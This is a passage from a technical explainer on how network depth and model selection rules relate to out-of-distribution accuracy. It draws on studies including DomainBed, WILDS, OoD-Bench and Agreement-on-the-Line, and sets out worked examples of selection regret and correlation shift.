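- Ψ is the utility, a number from 0 to 1 that is low when a network compresses its clouds more than it needs to

For two classes with invented values of D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N_crit is about 11. If D falls to 8, N_crit falls to about 9, so the training classes become easier to separate. But lowering D may also remove directions that new classes need.

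Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many learning rates, weight penalties and seeds, and fitted probes to CIFAR-100. The networks all had an ID test accuracy between 88% and 95%, but their OOD accuracy varied widely. Networks with a lower effective dimension or utility on CIFAR-10 did worse on the new classes. Across five architectures, they report that OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.95 with effective dimension and 0.12 to 0.76 with ID accuracy.

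The relationship held separately for ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers and for VGG networks with 13, 16 and 19. But each correlation is across training settings at a single depth, so these results do not show that deeper networks have a lower effective dimension. Untrained networks have very high-dimensional features yet generalise poorly, so the measure is useful only for comparing networks with similar ID accuracy.

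They then applied the measures to 20 architectures for which PyTorch, a software library, offers older and newer sets of trained weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. Effective dimension and utility correctly predicted which set would do better on new classes in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Based on the published accuracies, choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right in only about a third of the same comparisons.

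The two versions of ResNet-152 show how far ID and OOD accuracy can move apart without any change in depth:

| ResNet-152 | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.3% | 82.3% |
| Cars | 48.0% | 40.6% |
| Aircraft | 35.5% | 23.2% |
| Average of nine new datasets | 62.5% | 59.6% |

The newer training recipe raised ID accuracy by 4.0 points but lowered average accuracy on new classes by 2.9 points, so a difference in recipe can be mistaken for an effect of depth on new classes too. The recipe matters less when people retrain the whole network on the new task, because both sets of weights then reach similar accuracy.

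Larger networks did better on new classes when the training recipe stayed about the same. ImageNet accuracy with the older weights rises from 74.1% to 80.4% between the 400MF and 16GF versions of RegNet-Y, a family of convolutional networks, and average accuracy on the nine new datasets rises from 60.5% to 66.2%. But the larger model is mainly wider, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of depth.

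### Shifts that keep the same classes

The link between compression and OOD accuracy does not extend to corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, Chou and colleagues found that ID test accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy, though not always a reliable one. The classes in CIFAR-10-C stay the same, so a network that has discarded the differences between dog breeds can still recognise a blurry dog.

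Late layers can still cause problems under shifts of this kind. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze trained networks and fitted linear classifiers to their earlier layers using only the original training images. They used some held-out OOD images to choose the best layer. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of that layer's classifier with that of a classifier refitted in the same way to the last layer's features. MultiCelebA is a version of the CelebA task with several misleading clues.

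| Dataset | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The gains were much smaller under other shifts. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points, depending on the network. On ImageNet-R, it rose by only 0.3 points.

On Waterbirds, the last layer still contained the information about the birds. When Uselis and Oh trained the classifiers on OOD images instead, worst-group accuracy was 93.9% using the last layer's features and 94.0% using those of the layer before it. This agrees with the earlier finding that refitting the last layer on balanced groups removes most of the error. But a classifier trained on ordinary data relies more on the background when it uses the last layer's features.

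Corrupted CIFAR images gave a different result. Even with classifiers trained on corrupted images, an earlier layer of a ResNet was 6.3 points better than the last one on CIFAR-10-C and 1.6 points better on CIFAR-100-C. Late layers therefore seem to discard some information that helps with corrupted images, though perhaps less of it when the network trains on more classes.

To find out why earlier layers do better on rare groups, Uselis and Oh measured how far test images lie from training images of the same group, such as blond men:

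sensitivity = |1 − d(train, test) / d(train, train)|

Here d is the average squared distance between the features of two images. In an invented example where d is 10 among blond men in the training set and 15 between them and blond men in the test set, the sensitivity is 0.5. A value of zero means the test images are no further from the training images than the training images are from one another. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, sensitivity for rare groups was much higher in the last layer than in earlier ones. Uselis and Oh suggest that late layers may memorise the few rare training images, so new images of the same group get different features.

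All these comparisons are between layers of one network. An early layer of a ResNet-50 differs from a shallower network because training adjusts all the layers together, so the early layers learn features that the later ones can use. A network's last layers can therefore be worse for a rare group than its middle layers even if a deeper network does better overall, as deeper pretrained ResNets did on Waterbirds. Uselis and Oh did not compare ResNets of different depths on the same task, so their results do not show whether adding layers makes this problem worse.

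## Choosing a network by validation error

The earlier experiments compare networks on labelled OOD images, but someone choosing between networks of different depths often has no such images and keeps the network with the lowest validation error. This rule is a reasonable default, since in two of three large comparisons it did better than rules designed to find networks that work well on images from new sources. The best available network can still outperform the one this rule selects, by anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points.

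### Selection regret

Selection regret is the OOD accuracy lost by choosing the network with the best ID accuracy instead of the one with the best OOD accuracy. If f* is the candidate with the highest ID accuracy, then

regret = max_f acc_OOD(f) − acc_OOD(f*)

where the maximum runs over all candidates f. The table shows invented accuracies for four networks at two new hospitals.

| Layers | ID accuracy | Hospital A | Hospital B |
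|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| 34 | 92% | 74% | 71% |
| 50 | 93% | 77% | 62% |
| 101 | 94% | 75% | 72% |

Choosing by validation error selects the 101-layer network. At hospital A the 50-layer network is better, so the regret is 2 points. At hospital B the 101-layer network is the best, so the regret is zero. Regret is higher at hospital A even though ID accuracy correlates more strongly with accuracy there (0.86) than at hospital B (0.63). This can happen because regret depends only on the selected network and the best one. Picking a network at random would give an average regret of 3 points at hospital A and almost 6 at hospital B.

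Some of the earlier results give the regret directly. Among the ordinary ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, ResNet-152 was the most accurate on both the original and the re-collected ImageNet photographs, so choosing it gives zero regret. Of the two VGG networks trained on large images with augmentation, the 17-layer one had the higher ID accuracy but was 2 points worse on new classes, so choosing it gives a regret of 2 points.

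Chance variation between training runs can produce regret even if depth has no effect. Suppose four networks have the same expected accuracy at a new hospital, but the accuracy of single runs has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, as in the tissue experiments. The best of four runs will on average be about 1.03 standard deviations, or 6.6 points, above the mean. If ID accuracy is unrelated to this variation, the average regret is also 6.6 points. A large regret from single runs is therefore weak evidence that the rule chose the wrong depth.

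### Why DomainBed and WILDS disagree

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a set of seven image tasks that each contain several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. Researchers train on all sources but one and test on the remaining one. For every training method and test source, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of training settings, and they repeated the whole study three times. They compared three ways to choose among the 20 networks:

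- ID validation sets aside 20% of each training source, pools these images and selects the network with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-source-out validation trains a network without one of the training sources, tests it on that source, and repeats this for each training source. It selects the settings with the best average and trains a final network on all the sources.
- Oracle selection uses labelled images from the test source itself. It shows how much better a choice is possible, but it isn't a fair way to compare methods.

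In-distribution validation generally selected better networks than leaving one source out. But on WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that a validation set from a separate out-of-distribution source was as good as in-distribution validation or better.

These results can both be right, because the two OOD procedures differ:

| | DomainBed | WILDS |
|---|---|---|
| OOD validation data | Each training source in turn | Separate sources, fixed in advance |
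| Network tested on these data | One trained on fewer sources than the final network | The final network itself |
| Typical difference between sources | Style of image | Camera, hospital or year |

Leaving out one of three training sources means training on only two, and the best settings for two may not be the best for three. Accuracy on cartoons may also be a poor guide to accuracy on sketches. On the WILDS tissue task, by contrast, the validation and test sources are at least of the same kind, since both are hospitals that supplied no training data. ID accuracy is an unusually poor guide on this task, so an OOD validation set has more room to help.

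DomainBed's searches did not vary network depth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a ResNet-50 for every task except the two with handwritten digits, because "larger ResNets are known to generalize better". Most earlier work on two of the tasks had used ResNet-18. Their main finding was that ordinary training matched or beat methods designed for data from new sources (85.7% against 84.5% on one task). Some of that advantage may come from the deeper network.

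### When the validation data reward a misleading clue

Researchers still had no agreed selection rule a year later. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, used ID validation for three datasets, OOD validation for two, and labelled images from the test source for two more. They also distinguish two kinds of shift, which helps explain when ID validation fails. In a diversity shift, the new images have features that the training images lack, or the reverse. In a correlation shift, the same features appear in both, but their link with the label changes. For a feature z with a few possible values, the size of the correlation shift is

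D_cor = ½ Σ_z √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

where p describes the training data, q the test data and y the label. Suppose half of all digits are red and half green, and colour indicates the right one of two labels 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test data. Each colour contributes 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8 to the sum, so D_cor is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A network that uses only colour then has an ID accuracy of 90% and an OOD accuracy of 10%. If shape gives the right label 75% of the time in both ID and OOD data, a network that uses only shape has an accuracy of 75% on each. Selecting by ID validation accuracy picks the colour network, with a regret of 65 points. More ID validation images would only make this choice more certain. For two datasets, coloured digits and a modified CelebA, Ye and colleagues selected networks using images from the test source.

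Choosing a network by in-distribution (ID) validation error can work even when there is a measurable correlation shift. Ye and colleagues also found such a shift between ImageNet and its re-collected version, but ResNet-152 was the best ordinary ResNet on both sets.

The training recipe can matter far more than the selection rule. Ye and colleagues and Koh and colleagues both used an OOD validation set to select networks for tissue slides, but ordinary training reached 94.7% accuracy at the new hospital in Ye's study and 70.3% in Koh's. Ye and colleagues adapted their code from DomainBed, whose standard recipe includes random colour changes. These changes probably explain part of the difference, because similar ones improved accuracy on new stains in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

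### New combinations of familiar attributes

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks recognise new combinations of attributes they have already learned. For example, a network trained on yellow apples and green bananas might have to recognise a green apple. The paper compares rules for choosing when to stop training, using more than 3,600 training runs on five datasets of simple objects. The networks included ResNets, DenseNets and transformers, but the rules were not used to choose between architectures.

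On average, networks selected by in-distribution (ID) validation had test accuracy 9.26 points below that of the most accurate version from any point in the same run. With out-of-distribution (OOD) validation, the average gap was 9.97 points. The OOD validation set contained only one combination of attributes missing from the training data, which may be why it didn't help.

They also tried a mixed score:

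score = ID accuracy + (OOD accuracy − 100) / 10

On the mixed score, a network with 99% ID and 60% OOD validation accuracy gets 95, and one with 96% and 80% gets 94. The rule selects the first, although its OOD accuracy is 20 points lower. Camposampiero and colleagues gave OOD accuracy so little weight to avoid choosing networks that had not yet learned the training task well. Choosing by the mixed score did no better than choosing by ID validation alone.

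In the main experiments, almost every network had perfect in-distribution accuracy, so in-distribution validation couldn't rank most of them. This may explain much of the remaining gap. But the score of the best version of each run is also the maximum of many noisy measurements, so the true loss is probably somewhat smaller than 9 points.

### Six searches in medical imaging

In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), Kutlusan and Li trained models to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect outline scores 1. They based all their choices on in-distribution validation, then checked whether other choices would have done better on images from elsewhere.

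| Images | Model | Setting varied | OOD test sets on which another setting did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | DINOv2, bias terms only | Learning rate | 1 of 3 |
| Polyps | Plain U-Net | Learning rate | 2 of 3 |
| Polyps | U-Net with shortcuts | Learning rate | At least 1 of 3 |
| Skin | DINOv2, bias terms only | Learning rate | 1 of 3 |
| Breast | DINOv2, small added matrices | Size of the matrices | At least 1 of 2 |
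| Breast | DINOv2, bias terms only | Learning rate | None of 2 |

DINOv2 is a transformer pretrained on 142 million images. Kutlusan and Li retrained only a small part of the transformer in these searches. A U-Net is a convolutional network that outlines objects. None of the searches varied depth.

In five of the six searches, the selected setting was not the best on every OOD test set. That is a demanding standard, because a rule that picked the best setting 80% of the time on each of three independent test sets would be right on all three only 51% of the time. The gaps between the selected and best settings were also tiny where Kutlusan and Li report them. In the first search, the selected learning rate scored 0.009 below the best one on one OOD set, while two runs with identical settings had differed by up to 0.013. Averaged over the three sets, the selected rate scored highest of the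 four, at 0.757 against 0.744 for the runner-up. The two sets in the plain U-Net's row are not independent, because one contains all the images in the other.

The fifth search is the closest to a choice of depth, because it varied how much of the model could adapt. Going from the smallest to the largest matrices raised the validation score by 0.046 but lowered the two OOD scores by 0.003 and 0.004. Choosing by validation error did almost no harm here, but it would have given a misleading estimate of the gain under distribution shift.

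Choosing between kinds of model could cost much more. These are the Dice scores for breast lesions:

| Model | ID validation | First new source | Second new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain U-Net | 0.818 | 0.655 | 0.632 |
| U-Net with shortcuts | 0.824 | 0.646 | 0.598 |
| Adapted DINOv2 | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.705 |

Choosing by in-distribution (ID) validation error selects the U-Net with shortcuts, which is the worst of the three networks on both new sources. The regret is 0.067 on one and 0.107 on the other. The validation set had only 54 images, so its ranking is uncertain, but the adapted DINOv2 also did better than both U-Nets on every other out-of-distribution (OOD) set. DINOv2 has a different architecture from the U-Nets and far more pretraining, so the result does not show how much performance would be lost by choosing between two depths this way.

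### ImageNet accuracy as a guide to practical tasks

People also use ImageNet accuracy to choose a pretrained network for a different task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested this practice with 19 networks on six real-world datasets. They tuned the training settings separately for each network, retrained it on each dataset and tested it on held-out images from the same source. The results therefore cover transfer to new tasks but not to new image sources. Even the wildlife test used only camera locations that also supplied training images.

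All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100. The slope is the number of points gained per point of ImageNet accuracy among networks above 70% on ImageNet. The last column shows the loss in score from choosing the best ImageNet network, EfficientNet-B4, instead of the best network for the task.

| Task | Slope | ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | VGG-13 to VGG-16 | Loss with EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
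| Animals in camera images | 0.11 | +0.1 | +0.9 | 5.0 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.9 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Skin cancer | 0.05 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.6 |

Extra depth hardly improved accuracy on the six tasks. ResNet-152 is 2.2 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but only 0.1 points more accurate on average across the tasks. The deeper VGG network gained 1.8 points on ImageNet and 0.1 on average across the tasks. Most of the differences on individual tasks are too small to distinguish from chance. For the camera images, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 0.4 points.

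Most networks already exceeded 99% on the satellite images, so there was little left to gain. That doesn't explain the result for eye disease, because the winning entry in a public competition on that dataset scored 93.6 on the hidden test set. Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 89.6 on that test set with larger images, more augmentation and extra training data, and their deeper ResNet-152 scored 89.0.

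Fang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy is a better guide to performance on other web images than on practical tasks. They found the usual strong relationship on CIFAR-10, which also comes from the web. For practical tasks, a network's average performance on the other five datasets was generally more informative than its ImageNet accuracy. On eye disease, this average explained 71% of the variation between networks, compared with 34% for ImageNet accuracy (both figures adjusted for the number of predictors). Results on other practical tasks may therefore be more useful than ImageNet accuracy for choosing a network's depth for a new medical task.

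### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Unlabelled images from a new source are often easy to get. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use them to estimate OOD accuracy. The agreement between two networks h and h′ is the share of images on which they predict the same class:

Agr(h, h′) = P(h(x) = h′(x))

Measuring it takes no labels. When ID and OOD accuracy follow a common linear trend, ID and OOD agreement between pairs of neural networks do too, and the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

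1. Train several networks and measure each pair's agreement on ID validation images and on unlabelled OOD images.
2. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a straight line, OOD agreement = a × ID agreement + b.
3. Check how well the line fits. A poor fit is a warning that ID accuracy may not predict OOD accuracy either.
4. If the fit is good, convert a network's ID accuracy to the probit scale, multiply it by a, add b and convert the result back to a percentage.

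| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected ImageNet | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Fog on CIFAR-10 | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue slides | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

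For the re-collected ImageNet photographs, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. ResNet-50's ID accuracy of 76.1% is 0.710 on the probit scale, so its estimated accuracy on these photographs is 0.972 × 0.710 − 0.274 = 0.416, or 66.1%. The same calculation for ResNet-152 gives 68.7%. Recht and colleagues measured 63.3% for ResNet-50 and 67.0% for ResNet-152. The estimated gain from the extra layers is 2.6 points, and the measured gain is 3.7.

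Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 points with their full method on datasets where the agreement line fits well. The estimates were worse on the wildlife and tissue images, but still better than those of competing methods. Nobody knows why the agreement line matches the accuracy line, and the match does not hold for older methods such as random forests or nearest neighbours. Two networks can agree because they make the same mistake, for example if both rely on the colour of a stain.

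As long as the slope is positive, this simple form gives a higher OOD estimate to a network with higher ID accuracy, so using it leads to the same choice of depth as using ID accuracy alone. It shows whether that choice is likely to be sound and roughly how much accuracy the extra layers will add, but it can't identify a shallow network that does better than the trend.

### Choosing between two depths in practice

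When no images from the new source are available, the network with the lower validation error is usually the best choice, provided the difference is larger than the variation between seeds. Otherwise, the choice can be based on cost or speed. If the training data contain a known misleading clue, it also helps to compare errors on the groups for which the clue is wrong. If the data come from several hospitals or cameras, leaving out one at a time and testing on it is a useful check, despite the method's weak results on DomainBed. With two depths and three hospitals, this takes six extra training runs.

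Unlabelled images from the new source make it possible to limit the regret in advance. Two networks can differ in accuracy only on images where their predictions differ, so

|acc_OOD(h) − acc_OOD(h′)| ≤ 1 − Agr_OOD(h, h′)

If a 50-layer and a 101-layer network agree on 97% of the new images, choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy by at most 3 points. If they agree on 80%, the loss could be as large as 20 points, and it is worth checking whether the agreement line fits. Two networks give only one pair, which isn't enough to fit a line, but ten give 45. Versions saved during training can supply more points, since Baek and colleagues found that these lie on the same line.

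If there is money to label a few images, the most useful are those on which the two networks disagree. Suppose two networks for detecting tumours disagree on 10% of patches. Each patch either contains a tumour or doesn't, so exactly one network is right whenever they disagree. If the deeper one is right on 60% of these patches, it is 2 points more accurate overall (6% − 4%). Detecting this difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 195 labelled disagreements. With patches chosen at random, it would take about 1,950 labels, because the networks would agree on nine in ten of them.

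These numbers assume that the patches are independent, so the labels should cover as many slides and patients as possible. Even then, the test compares two particular trained networks, and training new ones at the same two depths could reverse the result. When there are many candidates, some randomly chosen labelled images should be held out from the selection, because the chosen network's score on the images used to select it will usually be too high.
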